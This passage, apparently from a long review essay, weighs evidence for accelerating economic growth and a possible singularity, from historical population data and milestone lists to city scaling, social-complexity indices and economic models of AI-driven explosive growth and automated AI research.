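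Kremer argued that random errors should hide a link between population and growth, not create one. That is true, but guesses that follow a smooth curve aren't random. Rounding adds another error that depends on population size, because McEvedy and Jones rounded small populations to the nearest 100,000 and the largest to the nearest 25 million. Their figures show Portugal growing by 39% in the fifteenth century, but with rounding alone, the unrounded growth could have been anywhere from about 20% to about 60%.

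Guinnane shows that such problems can change a published result. Nathan Nunn and Nancy Qian had used the atlas to estimate how much the potato increased population in the Old World. The atlas divides Africa into only 12 regions, so they had to split the regional totals among countries, which gave every country in a region the same growth rate. When Guinnane removed these African countries, the potato's effect was no longer statistically significant.

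### What should we conclude from bad data?

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel finds very little support for the claim that the economy's growth rate tended to rise in proportion to its size from the start of farming until the twentieth century. He traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. When he fitted a curve to the population figures up to 1700, the exponent B came out between roughly −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes a constant growth rate and excludes Kremer's value of 1, but Garfinkel gives the result little weight because the data are so poor.

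Garfinkel also looked at newer archaeological and genetic data. He thought the best-founded datasets were weakly in tension with hyperbolic growth, but gave about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon evidence can't distinguish hyperbolic growth from a one-off change. He had hoped that genetic estimates would at least track changes in total population. A commenter pointed out that if one tribe wipes out another and then multiplies, genetic diversity can fall while the number of people rises, and Garfinkel agreed that this probably made the estimates unusable for this purpose. He concluded that a single transition around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration.

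Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, even though any value above zero leads to a blow-up, and Garfinkel accepted this. The objection matters because the top of Garfinkel's range for B is just below Roodman's estimate of 0.55, so the data up to 1700 are a much weaker argument against Roodman than against Kremer.

Christiano agreed with the review that much of the historical data is made up, often by people with a model of population growth in mind. He also agreed that an error of a factor of 1.5 in the AD 1 figure would be enough to remove the acceleration before 1500. But he didn't think this counted against continuous acceleration. Discarding the figures between AD 1 and 1500 removes some evidence for it, but also some of the best evidence against it, since growth in those centuries was slower than a smooth acceleration would predict. In the remaining data,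 from after 1500, growth clearly accelerates, and Christiano says a series of three exponentials fits that period terribly.

Garfinkel replied that a transition lasting a few centuries and spreading from country to country needn't look like a neat sum of exponentials. He added that most population figures for 1500 to 1800 are still guesses.

They also disagree about how much weight to give each period. If growth tends to speed up after a certain number of doublings of output, periods with many doublings are the most informative. In Roodman's series, output doubled about seven times between 10,000 BC and 1500 and eight times between 1500 and 2019, so the last five centuries would count for more than the previous 11,500 years. If a speed-up is equally likely in any century, the long premodern record counts for far more, and losing it is a much bigger problem.

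The data can't settle whether growth was already speeding up before 1500, but nobody in this argument doubts that modern growth is faster. Even if only 4,000 people had been alive in 10,000 BC, a thousandth of the usual estimate, the population would have needed to grow by an average of just 0.1% a year to reach 425 million by 1500. Since then it has grown by about 0.55% a year.

### Why rescaling the past doesn't help

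Roodman scaled the oldest output figures up or down by a factor of 2.7, and later ones by less, using factors taken from HYDE's margins of error. His blow-up date stayed between 2043 and 2050, and B stayed between 0.49 and 0.62.

This is a fair test of whether the ancient figures are all too high or all too low, but not of whether the figure for one date is wrong relative to those for neighbouring dates, which is how an author's preference for a particular curve would distort the series. You can see the difference by applying Roodman's factors to his output figures for 10,000 BC, AD 1 and 1500, and then changing only the population in AD 1.

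| Version of the series | Yearly output growth, 10,000 BC to AD 1 | Yearly output growth, AD 1 to 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman's figures | 0.039% | 0.083% |
| All multiplied | 0.036% | 0.054% |
| All divided | 0.041% | 0.113% |
| Only AD 1 changed, to 300 million people | 0.045% | 0.045% |

Growth speeds up after AD 1 in both rescaled versions. Changing the single figure makes it constant. (Output growth doesn't fall, as population growth did, because income per person in Roodman's series rises by a third between AD 1 and 1500.)

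Rescaling the historical output estimates barely changes Roodman's blow-up date, because the date depends mainly on the contrast between slow ancient growth and fast modern growth, which remains under any reasonable rescaling. The small range of blow-up dates is therefore not evidence that growth accelerated before 1500. Replacing his output series with De Long's, which changes output at some dates relative to others, has a larger effect. With both series ending in 2000, the median blow-up date moves from 2031 to 2022.

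Roodman also gave the oldest figures only a third of the weight of modern ones. But his reasoning for those weights assumes that errors at successive dates are independent, and they aren't if one author drew a curve through the figures. A better test would change the figure for each date separately, or simulate historians who fill gaps with smooth curves and check how often the method finds an acceleration that never happened.

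### Other limits of the record

Widely spaced figures can miss short bursts of growth and disasters, even if each figure is accurate. Roodman's series shows world population falling by only 3% between 1300 and 1400 because it has no figure for the years just after the Black Death.

Output is also hard to compare over long periods because the goods change. Economists correct for inflation by pricing the same goods at two dates, but they can't do this for goods like antibiotics, which didn't exist in 1800. De Long's fourfold adjustment is meant to allow for this. He wrote that he would be extremely unhappy with his present income if he could only buy things that existed before 1800. Newberry objects that someone who grew up in 1800 wouldn't miss the newer goods. This is a good point about happiness, but it doesn't settle how much more the modern economy produces.

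The date when growth seems to begin can depend on which goods are used to measure living standards. Howes, commenting on Garfinkel's essay, cites Gregory Clark's comparison of what English workers could afford. In that comparison, living standards measured by what a farm labourer bought at the time fell after the Middle Ages and only passed their medieval level in the nineteenth century, but they rose steadily from about 1500 if measured by what a middle-class American buys today.

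Better statistics wouldn't increase the number of transitions, which is two, or three if you count the start of human growth. Cold Takes defends Hanson's forecast as a reasonable best guess if growth modes follow a regular pattern, but sees no strong reason to think they do. Separate regional histories could provide more cases. Roodman considered using them but gave up because Eurasia dominates the world total and McEvedy and Jones give only seven figures for the Americas through 1500.

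Finally, only a civilisation that survived can study its own growth. In Roodman's fit to the full million years, early humanity had about a 2% chance of achieving lasting growth. He suggests that the model may be badly incomplete, or that we were lucky and could not have observed anything else. If the model were right and a thousand worlds had started like ours, growth would have died out in about 978 of them, and only the other 22 would have economists to study it. Those economists could correctly report that growth had accelerated, but they couldn't learn from their own past how often growth dies out.

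## Do lists of milestones and inventions converge on a date?

Some writers use only the dates of important events, which avoids the need to estimate ancient population and output. They list turning points in evolution and culture, such as the origin of life, stone tools, farming and the steam engine, and find that the gaps between them shrink over time. If the gaps shrink fast enough, their sum is finite, so infinitely many turning points would have to occur before a certain date. The French philosopher François Meyer argued in 1947 that evolution had sped up in a regular way. Kurzweil, Modis and the Russian physicist Alexander Panov later published lists that run up to the present.

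### Adding up the gaps

If the first gap lasts L years and each later gap is g times shorter, the total is

L (1 + 1/g + 1/g² + ...) = gL/(g − 1),

as Chaline, Nottale and Grou (1999) explain in *L'arbre de la vie a-t-il une structure fractale ?*, a study of evolutionary trees. Gaps of 900, 300 and 100 years and so on never add up to more than 1,350 years.

Panov (2005), in *Scaling law of the biological evolution*, listed 19 "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life four billion years ago to the information revolution of 1950. He numbered them from zero and fitted the formula

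date of event n = T − D/αⁿ,

where T is the limiting date, D is the length of the whole period and α is the factor by which the gaps shrink. He found that α was 2.67 ± 0.15 and T was 2004 ± 15.

| Gap between | Panov's dates (million years) | Constant factor of 2.67 (million years) |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of life and oxygen crisis | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Oxygen crisis and Cambrian explosion | 930 | 936 |
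| Cambrian explosion and rise of reptiles | 335 | 351 |
| Rise of reptiles and rise of mammals | 169 | 131 |
| Rise of mammals and spread of apes | 42 | 49 |
| Spread of apes and first hominids | 19.5 | 18 |

With a first gap of 2.5 billion years, the sum is 2.5 × 2.67/1.67, or 4.00 billion years, which puts the limit close to the present. The limit can't be dated more precisely from the early gaps, because varying α within Panov's margin of error moves it from about 126 million years ago to 145 million years from now. His margin of 15 years comes from the last few events, since a small change in T noticeably affects only them.

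After 1950, the formula puts the next revolutions in about 1984, 1996, 2001 and 2003, with infinitely many more before the limit. Panov warned that the formula only describes the past and can't support serious predictions about the far future. He concluded that a four-billion-year cycle of evolution was near its end.

### Two lists and one hyperbola

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, analysed Panov's list together with one that Modis compiled and Kurzweil used in *The Singularity Is Near*. He calculated a rate of change for each event by dividing 1 by the number of years until the next event, then fitted a hyperbola to these rates.

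| | Modis–Kurzweil list | Panov's list |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 27, from the Milky Way to the internet | 20, from the origin of life to the collapse of communism in 1991 |
| Milestones per year in year t | 2.054/(2029 − t)^1.003 | 1.886/(2027 − t)^1.01 |
| R² (share of variation explained) | 0.9989 | 0.9991 |

A hyperbola fits this acceleration much better than the exponential curve Kurzweil had described. Korotayev had doubted such lists and still has many complaints about their events and dates. But the similarity of the two equations persuaded him that the pattern was real, because Modis and Panov had worked independently with no sources in common.

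He also noticed that the equations resemble the 1960 population forecast, and he cites a possible explanation by Alexey Fomin. Human population grew by a factor of roughly 2.5 to 2.8 between one of Panov's revolutions and the next, and the gaps between revolutions shrank by about the same factor, as they would if population followed a hyperbola. The milestones of human history might therefore mark each time population had grown by about that factor. But this explanation relies on the same poor population estimates, and it doesn't account for the events before humans existed.

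Korotayev doesn't expect an explosion in 2027 or 2029. Population stopped following its hyperbolic curve in the early 1970s, decades before the predicted blow-up, and he believes the rate of milestones has begun to slow too. He therefore reads the date as a sign that acceleration is ending. The lists can't confirm this, because each contains only one event after 1973.

### How a list can converge by itself

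Part of the close fit is unavoidable. The gap after an event can't be longer than the time from that event to the limiting date, and unless the next event follows almost at once, the gap is a sizeable share of that time. So the gaps must shrink roughly in line with the time left. If each gap uses up a random share of the time left, between 20% and 80%, then after 25 gaps ten billion years have typically shrunk to about 55 years, and a straight line on a log-log plot has an R² of about 0.995.

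The real lists are more regular than the random ones. Gaps in the Modis–Kurzweil list typically differ from the fitted curve by about 20%, compared with roughly 40% in the random lists. A log-log plot makes both errors look small because its axes cover eight powers of ten. Some of the extra regularity may come from how Modis grouped events. One milestone combines the Cambrian explosion with the first reptiles, which appeared some 200 million years later. Another combines DNA, the transistor, nuclear energy, the Second World War and Sputnik.

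People also know the recent past in more detail. Someone compiling a list may count the invention of agriculture, which took thousands of years, as one event but count the telegraph and the transistor separately. If they pick about the same number of events from each tenfold range of age, such as 100 to 1,000 years ago and 1,000 to 10,000 years ago, the list will converge on their own time, whatever the true pace of change.

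The limiting dates should then track the year of writing, and several do. Korotayev reports that the American historian Henry Adams, writing in 1909, calculated a limit of 1921, although a second calculation gave 2025. In 2001, Sergey Grinchenko calculated a limit of 1981, and Panov got 2004 in an article published in 2005.

Chaline and colleagues partly addressed this problem by comparing their results with simulated lists of random dates, since any dates sorted into order will correlate strongly with their rank. For the main events from the origin of life to the primates, the probability of so good a fit by chance was less than one in a thousand. But the test doesn't rule out a list that is denser near the present because people know more about that period.

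Their best evidence against this explanation comes from sauropod dinosaurs, whose major branches appeared at shrinking intervals that converge about 139 million years ago. Knowing more about recent events can't explain a limit that far back. However, the sequence has only five events, and using another published timescale moves the limit to 122 million years ago. When Chaline and colleagues used the dates of all dinosaur families, they found no acceleration, which they attributed to mixing branches of different importance. According to Cash (2002), earlier research had found a slowdown in echinoderms, the group that includes starfish.

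The agreement between the 2027 and 2029 estimates is also fragile. In *Modelling singularities in macroevolution*, Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025) fitted the same two lists with a curve that had to match the last rate in each, and got 2058 for the Modis–Kurzweil list and 2016 for Panov's. They concluded that the estimate depends strongly on where the data end.

Korotayev's equation for the Modis–Kurzweil list also predicts new milestones after 1995, in about 2012, 2020 and 2024, each as important as the Industrial Revolution. The lists include no rule for deciding what counts as a milestone, so you could fill these places with the image-recognition program AlexNet, mRNA vaccines and AI agents, or you could count all recent AI as one milestone and conclude that the equation has failed.

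### Modis's S-curve

Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, thinks the milestones lie on an S-shaped curve instead. He used 13 sets of milestones and assumed that all the milestones were equally important. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one, so the added complexity is inversely proportional to that time. He fitted an exponential and a logistic curve, preferred the logistic, and concluded that complexity was already growing as fast as it ever would.

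Twenty years later, Modis updated *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* and pointed out that the exponential curve had implied milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, none of which had appeared. The logistic curve put the next one around 2033, and he suggested it might combine AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

*The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) uses a shorter list of 14 milestones, from the domestication of fire to AI. Modis now groups AI with big data and social media and dates them to 2023, ten years earlier than the logistic forecast and 15 years later than the first exponential one. He moves bioengineering and nanotechnology to a later milestone, around 2050.

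Modis fitted a bell-shaped curve to the complexity added by the first 13 milestones, with the milestone's number on the horizontal axis instead of its date. The R² is 0.98, but the curve peaks at milestone 13.7, after the last one he could measure. His evidence for a slowdown is that the gaps between milestones have been shrinking less, though none is longer than the one before it. Until the Industrial Revolution, each gap was on average about 2.5 times shorter than the one before. The last four gaps are 103, 46, 46 and 28 years, so the last three factors are 2.2, 1 and 1.6. Dating AI to 2012, the year of AlexNet, would raise the final factor to 2.7. Modis also forecasts that AI will add more complexity than the internet did, but on his measure this only means that the next milestone will come after 27 years instead of 28.

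His theoretical argument is an analogy with cream mixing into coffee. The swirls are most complex halfway through, and the cup is simple again once everything has mixed. But the cup becomes uniform because nothing disturbs it, whereas society receives a constant supply of energy.

Kurzweil's usual answer to such arguments is that each technology follows its own S-curve, and a new technology takes over when the old one levels off, as when transistors replaced vacuum tubes. On this view, a ceiling on one technology is not evidence of a ceiling on progress as a whole. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* also notes that Modis's figures could be the first half of a logistic curve, but could also be read in other ways.

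### Inventions as combinations

Bellina and colleagues propose that the hyperbola arises because new things come from combining old ones. Three tools give seven starting points for an invention: each tool alone, each of the three pairs, and all three together. Ten tools give 1,023, and twenty give more than a million. In general, M things give 2^M − 1 combinations.

Large combinations are harder to use, so the model multiplies the chance of success by a constant α, between 0 and 1, for every item in the combination. The number of things then grows according to

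dM/dt = ν(1 + α)^M,

where ν sets the pace. This grows faster than any power of M, so M becomes infinite at a finite date. The rate of new milestones follows the same kind of hyperbola that Korotayev fitted. The fitted values of α are 0.67 for the Modis–Kurzweil list and 0.84 for Panov's.

Combining existing technologies is a plausible source of new ones, but the model works less well for these lists, which include items such as the Milky Way and the first mammals. It isn't clear what combining those would mean. Bellina and colleagues also object to treating population and milestones as the same process. In their population model, only pairs matter and population itself follows a hyperbola, whereas for milestones the rate follows a hyperbola and the total rises only as a logarithm.

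They argue that the singularity exists only in the continuous version of the model, because real inventions come in separate steps. Working in steps, they predict milestones in 2045 and 2065, the second of which falls after the predicted blow-up in 2058. However, each gap between milestones is about two-thirds as long as the one before, so if the sequence continues, the milestones still converge on a date, about 2103.

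American patents from 1800 to 2020 provide counts instead of a chosen list. Patent examiners label each invention with codes for the technologies it uses. Bellina and colleagues found that the number of patents grew exponentially with the number of codes. Until about 1980, the number of codes grew linearly over time, so the number of patents grew exponentially, with no blow-up.

Their model doesn't explain why the codes grew so slowly. In the milestone model, every invention becomes an ingredient for the next, whereas most patents add no new code. The fitted equation gives about 821 patents per new code in 2020, and this ratio doubles with every 16,600 codes added. Whether combining inventions leads to a blow-up therefore depends on how often a combination produces a new building block.

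### Why larger cities might grow faster

In 2007, the physicists Luís Bettencourt and Geoffrey West and their colleagues compared cities of different sizes in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*. They found that many kinds of output were proportional to N^β, where N is a city's population and β is greater than 1. For patents in American cities, β was 1.27, so a city twice as large produced about 2.4 times as many. For total output, β was about 1.15 in China and 1.13 in Germany.

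They assumed that a city uses its output to maintain its existing population and to grow:

dN/dt = aN^β − mN.

Here, a measures how much growth the output can support, and m is the rate of upkeep. If β is above 1 and growth is positive, population reaches infinity in finite time. With β = 1.15, the scale exponent B is 0.15. A city growing at 2% a year would blow up in 333 years if it needed no upkeep. If upkeep took 5% a year and the city still grew at 2%, it would blow up in 167 years, because output would have to be larger and so would add more to growth as the city expanded.

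Bettencourt, West and colleagues expect a city to run short of resources before then and stagnate or collapse, unless a major innovation changes the constants and starts a new cycle. They found several bursts of faster-than-exponential growth in the history of New York. Larger cities have less time before each crisis. If the wait is proportional to N^(−0.15), doubling the population shortens it by about 10%. An endless series of cycles lasting 100, 90, 81 years and so on would add up to only about 1,000 years, so the innovations would converge on a date.

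The weakest step is using a comparison of cities at one time to predict how one city will grow. Large cities may be richer partly because skilled people move to them, which doesn't make the whole country richer to the same extent. The exponent β also depends on where researchers draw a city's boundaries. Elsa Arcaute and colleagues tried thousands of boundaries for cities in England and Wales and reported in 2015 that most measures, including income, grew roughly in proportion to population. If growth is proportional, β is 1 and the equation gives exponential growth.

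### Indices of social complexity

The historian Ian Morris tried to measure social development directly in *The Measure of Civilization* (2013). He scored the most developed parts of the West and East from 14,000 BC to AD 2000 on energy use per person, the size of the largest city, military power and information technology. He gave the highest value on each measure in 2000 a score of 250 points.

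The Western score reached about 43 in the first century AD, then fell, and did not pass that level until the 18th century. China under the Song dynasty came close to the same score around 1100 and also fell back. Morris calls this level a "hard ceiling" for farming societies, which they broke through only with fossil fuels. The pattern looks more like a threshold than a smooth acceleration, though the evidence for it is two cases in which a score rose to about this level and then fell.

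The modern rise depends heavily on how Morris weighted the four measures. The Western score rose from 170 in 1900 to 906 in 2000, or 1.7% a year. Military power and information technology contributed about 8 points in 1900 and 500 in 2000. Without them, the score would have risen by 0.9% a year.

The Seshat database, which covers past societies around the world, contains more measures, including population, territory, levels of government, writing and money. Peter Turchin and colleagues reported in 2018 that nine measures of complexity in 414 societies rose and fell largely together. Jaeweon Shin and colleagues found evidence of thresholds in these data in 2020. Societies first grew larger with little change in how they handled information. Further growth then seemed to require better writing, record-keeping and money.

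In 2024, Tobias Wand and Daniel Hoyer aligned the histories of 23 regions and found that one S-shaped curve fitted them well, with most of the rise taking about 2,500 years. Part of this shape may come from the scales used to measure the societies. Seshat, the database they used, records whether a society had things like writing or coins, so a society that has everything on the list can't score any higher. Population is measured on a logarithmic scale, which turns exponential growth into a straight line. Most of the records also stop before industrialisation, so nobody can use them to test whether industry brought a break in the curve.

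## Why did growth stop accelerating, and could AI restart it?

The usual explanation for the end of accelerating growth is the demographic transition. For most of history, extra output fed extra people, who produced extra ideas, which raised output again. Once richer families chose to have fewer children, extra output no longer led to extra people.

French birth rates began to fall before 1800. Most of north-western Europe followed around 1880, and much of Asia and Latin America after 1960. English women had about five children each in the 1870s and about two by the 1930s. Death rates usually fell first, so population growth rose before it declined. World population grew by about 0.5% a year in the nineteenth century and by a little over 2% a year in the 1960s. It now grows by less than 0.9%.

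Growth stopped accelerating earlier in the leading economies than in the world as a whole. Tom Davidson's report for Coefficient Giving puts the break in the loop at about 1880, and income per person in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant rate since about 1900. World output kept accelerating until the 1960s, as population growth was still speeding up in poorer countries and Europe and Japan were rebuilding after the Second World War and adopting American technology.

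The loop would have broken even if people hadn't chosen to have smaller families. Births alone can hardly make a population grow faster than 4% a year, and world output grew by 4.9% a year in the 1960s. When output grows faster than population can, the extra growth makes people richer instead of more numerous, as in Kremer's full model. If population grew by 4% a year forever and research got harder as fast as Bloom and colleagues estimate, technology would improve at a steady rate of about 1.3% a year.

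### Steady growth from ever more researchers

American income per person has grown steadily at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, as Jones notes in *AI and Our Economic Future*. The average since 1820 is slightly lower, about 1.7%. At 2% a year, income doubles every 35 years and rises twentyfold in 150. Electricity, antibiotics and computers all arrived during that time without a lasting change in the growth rate.

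In Jones's theory, it has taken more and more researchers to keep growth steady. If each researcher's contribution to growth falls by 5% a year, the number of researchers has to double every 14 years. Rich countries roughly kept up because their populations grew and a rising share of workers went into research. That share can't rise forever. About 1% of workers in rich countries are now researchers. If the workforce stopped growing and the number of researchers kept doubling every 14 years, every worker would be a researcher in about 93 years.

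After that, growth would depend on population. If the population grew by 1% a year, the same estimate of research difficulty implies that technology would grow by 0.3% a year. If the population stayed constant, growth would eventually fall to zero. Davidson therefore considers stagnation highly plausible this century. The theory is better at explaining why growth didn't accelerate than why it was so steady, since there is no obvious reason why changes in population, schooling and the share of workers in research should have added up to the same growth rate in every generation.

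### Machines in place of people

Tractors and looms raised output but did no research. Davidson argues that AI could restore the missing link, because output could pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas and so more output. Jones's research equation works for machines as well as people:

dA/dt = q R^λ A^(1−β).

Here A is technology and R is the number of researchers of either kind. The constant β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. Suppose that each 1% improvement in technology increases the research workforce by m%. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to A^(λm − β), so technology reaches infinity in finite time if

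λm > β.

| Who does the research | Rise in the research workforce from 1% better technology (m) | Blow-up if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| People at subsistence, with land's share one-third | 3% | β below 3 |
| People after the demographic transition | 0% | Never |
| AI programs on a fixed stock of chips | 1% | β below 1 |
| Machines built from output, with a fixed resource share of 10% | 10% | β below 10 |

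For AI programs on a fixed stock of chips, A is the efficiency of the software. Doubling it lets the same chips do twice as much research, so m is 1. Ord points out that this describes an explosion in the amount of machine labour and leaves out any gain in intelligence. Bloom and colleagues' estimate of 3.1 for β doesn't apply here, because they measured the productivity of the whole economy. The estimate does apply to machines built from output, where it is far below the limit of 10.

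Software alone can blow up only if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) also gives the time until the blow-up as 1/((λ − β)g) years, where g is the initial growth rate of efficiency. Suppose g is 92% a year, compounded continuously, a rate that would multiply efficiency by 2.5 each year. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the blow-up is 11 years away. Lowering β to 0.3 shortens that to less than four years, and raising β to 0.7 prevents the blow-up.

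Davidson defines explosive growth as more than 30% a year, which would double world output in under three years. He concluded that this was plausible by 2100 but far from certain. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, reports that he tentatively gave it a 30% probability this century if sufficiently advanced AI is developed.

Economists have been more doubtful. In the most comprehensive survey Davidson found, every expert thought it 90% likely that growth in income per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. But the survey showed them only twentieth-century growth and gave them no information about advanced AI. The experts rated their own expertise on the question at 6 out of 10.

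### Looking for early signs

*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017) works out what economic data should look like if information technology were about to cause explosive growth. The answer depends mainly on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily businesses can replace one input with another. If it is above 1, businesses can increasingly do without labour as computers get cheaper, but if it is below 1, the labour they still need limits output.

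In one of Nordhaus's simulations, labour is constant, capital improves by 10% a year and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth exceeds the range of the chart after about 70 years. The growth rate eventually rises exponentially, which makes this a Type I explosion, with output finite at every date. For his tests, he counted growth above 20% a year as a singularity and looked for six signs of it in American data.

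| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Close to 1, and impossible to tell apart from it | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rising | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rising | Up by almost 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive |
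| Capital growing ever faster than output | The ratio of capital to output had fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information technology's share of capital rising | Rising overall, though computers' share had recently fallen | Positive |
| Hidden productivity gains showing up in other industries | No broad acceleration outside information technology | Negative |

In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital receives about 80% of income. If the recent trend in capital's share continues, it will reach that level in about 2100, give or take 20 years. Information technology would take more than a century to reach 80% of all capital.

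Nordhaus also checked whether consumers were shifting their spending towards the goods that were getting cheaper fastest. Across 89 categories of spending from 1929 to 2012, they shifted slightly away from those goods, which slowed total growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

The journal version, Nordhaus (2021), came out before the recent surge in AI. Later figures on capital's share don't imply an earlier date. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) puts capital's share in American private business at 33% in 2000 and 42% in 2023. At that pace, it would reach 80% in about 2120.

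However, extending a trend in a straight line is a poor way to look for acceleration, because it assumes there won't be any. Capital's share may also be a poor sign of acceleration, since in one of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth speeds up for more than a century while capital's share stays near 36%.

### Tasks that stay slow

The number of transistors in a desktop computer has grown by a factor of 100 million since the 1970s, but Jones points out that the people who use these computers aren't 100 million times more productive. Computers do some tasks almost instantly, but people still have to do the rest. Economists call the slow tasks weak links or bottlenecks.

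If a group of tasks accounts for a share s of all spending and machines start doing them infinitely well, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)),

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks and is below 1. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so infinitely good software would raise output by about 2% if σ is 0.5. For all the mental work that people do, perhaps a third of the economy, the gain is less than a fifth if σ is 0.3. If σ is 0.75, output more than triples. This calculation holds the remaining tasks fixed, so it doesn't allow for AI inventing machines that can do those as well.

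Jones and Tonetti built a growth model in which better machines take over more tasks, including research, and so speed up the invention of better machines. They ran it first assuming that machines improve at the rate seen in American private business as a whole, then assuming that machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry.

| What happens to human tasks | Machines improve as in all private business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
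|---|---|---|
| About 3% never go to machines | A slow speed-up, then growth falls to a low rate | A larger speed-up, then growth falls to a low rate |
| The human share shrinks towards zero but never reaches it | Growth climbs very slowly towards 19% a year | Infinite income before 2060 |
| Machines eventually do everything | Infinite income, but only in the distant future | Infinite income before 2060 |

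With machines improving at the private-business rate, all three paths look the same for the next 75 years. Growth reaches only about 2.5% a year by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. The computer-industry version starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the long-run American rate, so it requires the economy to have sped up already.

When the human share shrinks towards zero, a single number, Φ, determines the outcome. A 1% rise in total output pays for research that eventually raises income per person by Φ%. That raises output again, which pays for more research. If population grows at rate n, the rounds of feedback add up to

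Φn + Φ²n + Φ³n + ... = Φn/(1 − Φ).

When Φ is 0.95 and population grows by 1% a year, income per person eventually grows by 19% a year. If Φ is above 1, the sum and the eventual level of income are both infinite. The computer-industry version has a Φ of 2.06.

The 19% figure is sensitive to its assumptions. If Φ were 0.90, the figure would be 9%. If capital's long-run share of income were 38% instead of 36%, Φ would pass 1 and income would blow up. If population stops growing, as the UN expects in the 2080s, the formula gives no long-run growth.

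The historical measurements behind the model are also uncertain. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over. They calculated that without new automation after 1950, private business would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. In their main estimate, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If ChatGPT's automation rates were double the true rates, that minimum would fall to 0.1 points.

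Aghion and colleagues' example of a blow-up without full automation doesn't answer the objection about weak links, because it assumes an elasticity of 1. With an elasticity below 1, growth can keep accelerating only if the share of tasks that need people keeps shrinking fast enough. Jones has since published another replacement for Aghion and colleagues' faulty proof, which he got from ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (2026).

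### Can AI research speed itself up?

Karthik Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, applied the same reasoning to AI research in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). He asks when progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. He separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work each chip does on those tasks.

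AI's efficiency and capability both have to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks ever faster, but the tasks people still do hold research back. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks and do less of each. Tadepalli calculates a return for each, which is the number of times it doubles when total research effort doubles. Capability is measured here as the most research that could get done if AI labour were unlimited. If both returns are above 1, there is a blow-up. If the lower one is exactly 1, growth settles at a constant rate, and if it is below 1, growth fades.

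| | Main estimate | 95% range | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return on efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Return on capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both above 1 | – | – | 49% |

Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges he chose for his inputs. His finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is firmer, because efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations. Estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ by a factor of ten, which is the largest source of uncertainty in his results.

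The return on efficiency already accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Other researchers' central estimates of similar returns are 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for image recognition and 1.89 for language models. These estimates fall on both sides of 1, so diminishing returns may or may not stop software progress from accelerating by itself.

Tadepalli estimates AI's capability from the growing length of tasks it can complete, assuming that it can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. His figures imply that better software alone removes about 70% of the remaining human share of AI research tasks each year. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the human share of tasks in the whole economy initially shrinks by 1.7% or 4% a year. This difference in speed matters more than any disagreement about whether bottlenecks exist. AI research happens mostly on computers, whereas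 Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that may resist automation include rewiring a building and running a kindergarten. But the 70% figure may well be too high, because length is not the only thing that makes a research task hard.

### Experiments, chips and time

Tadepalli's model leaves out the chips that AI researchers also need to train models and test their ideas. If the number of experiments limits research no matter how many researchers there are, R in the research equation stops growing. The growth rate of technology then falls in proportion to A^(−β), and the explosion never starts.

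The main reply is that better software also lets experiments use less computing power, so the same chips can run more of them. This helps most with ideas that researchers can test on small models, and less with ideas whose value shows only in the largest ones. The estimates Tadepalli cites for how well research labour can replace computing power range from not at all to quite easily, so this objection is still open.

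Experiments also take time, and a blow-up can't happen if each generation of AI takes some minimum time to build and test. Ord expects faster-than-exponential progress to end roughly when developers can no longer shorten this cycle. Capabilities could still have risen enormously by then.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) model a surge in AI progress that ends as software approaches the limits of efficiency. They estimate a 60% chance that the surge would compress more than three years of recent AI progress into one year, assuming that AI can fully automate AI research. The size of the surge depends on how much AI speeds up research at the start, the returns to further research, and how far software is from its limits. Returns above 1 make progress accelerate temporarily.

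### From better software to a larger economy

Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth, even without automated research, because machines could build more machines. Automating research alone may not be enough, so better AI software doesn't necessarily make the whole economy grow explosively.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) studies how progress in one field helps others. Better software can help engineers design better chips, which run more software. Higher output also pays for more research in every field. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedbacks together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. So a field that could not keep accelerating by itself can do so with help from other fields.

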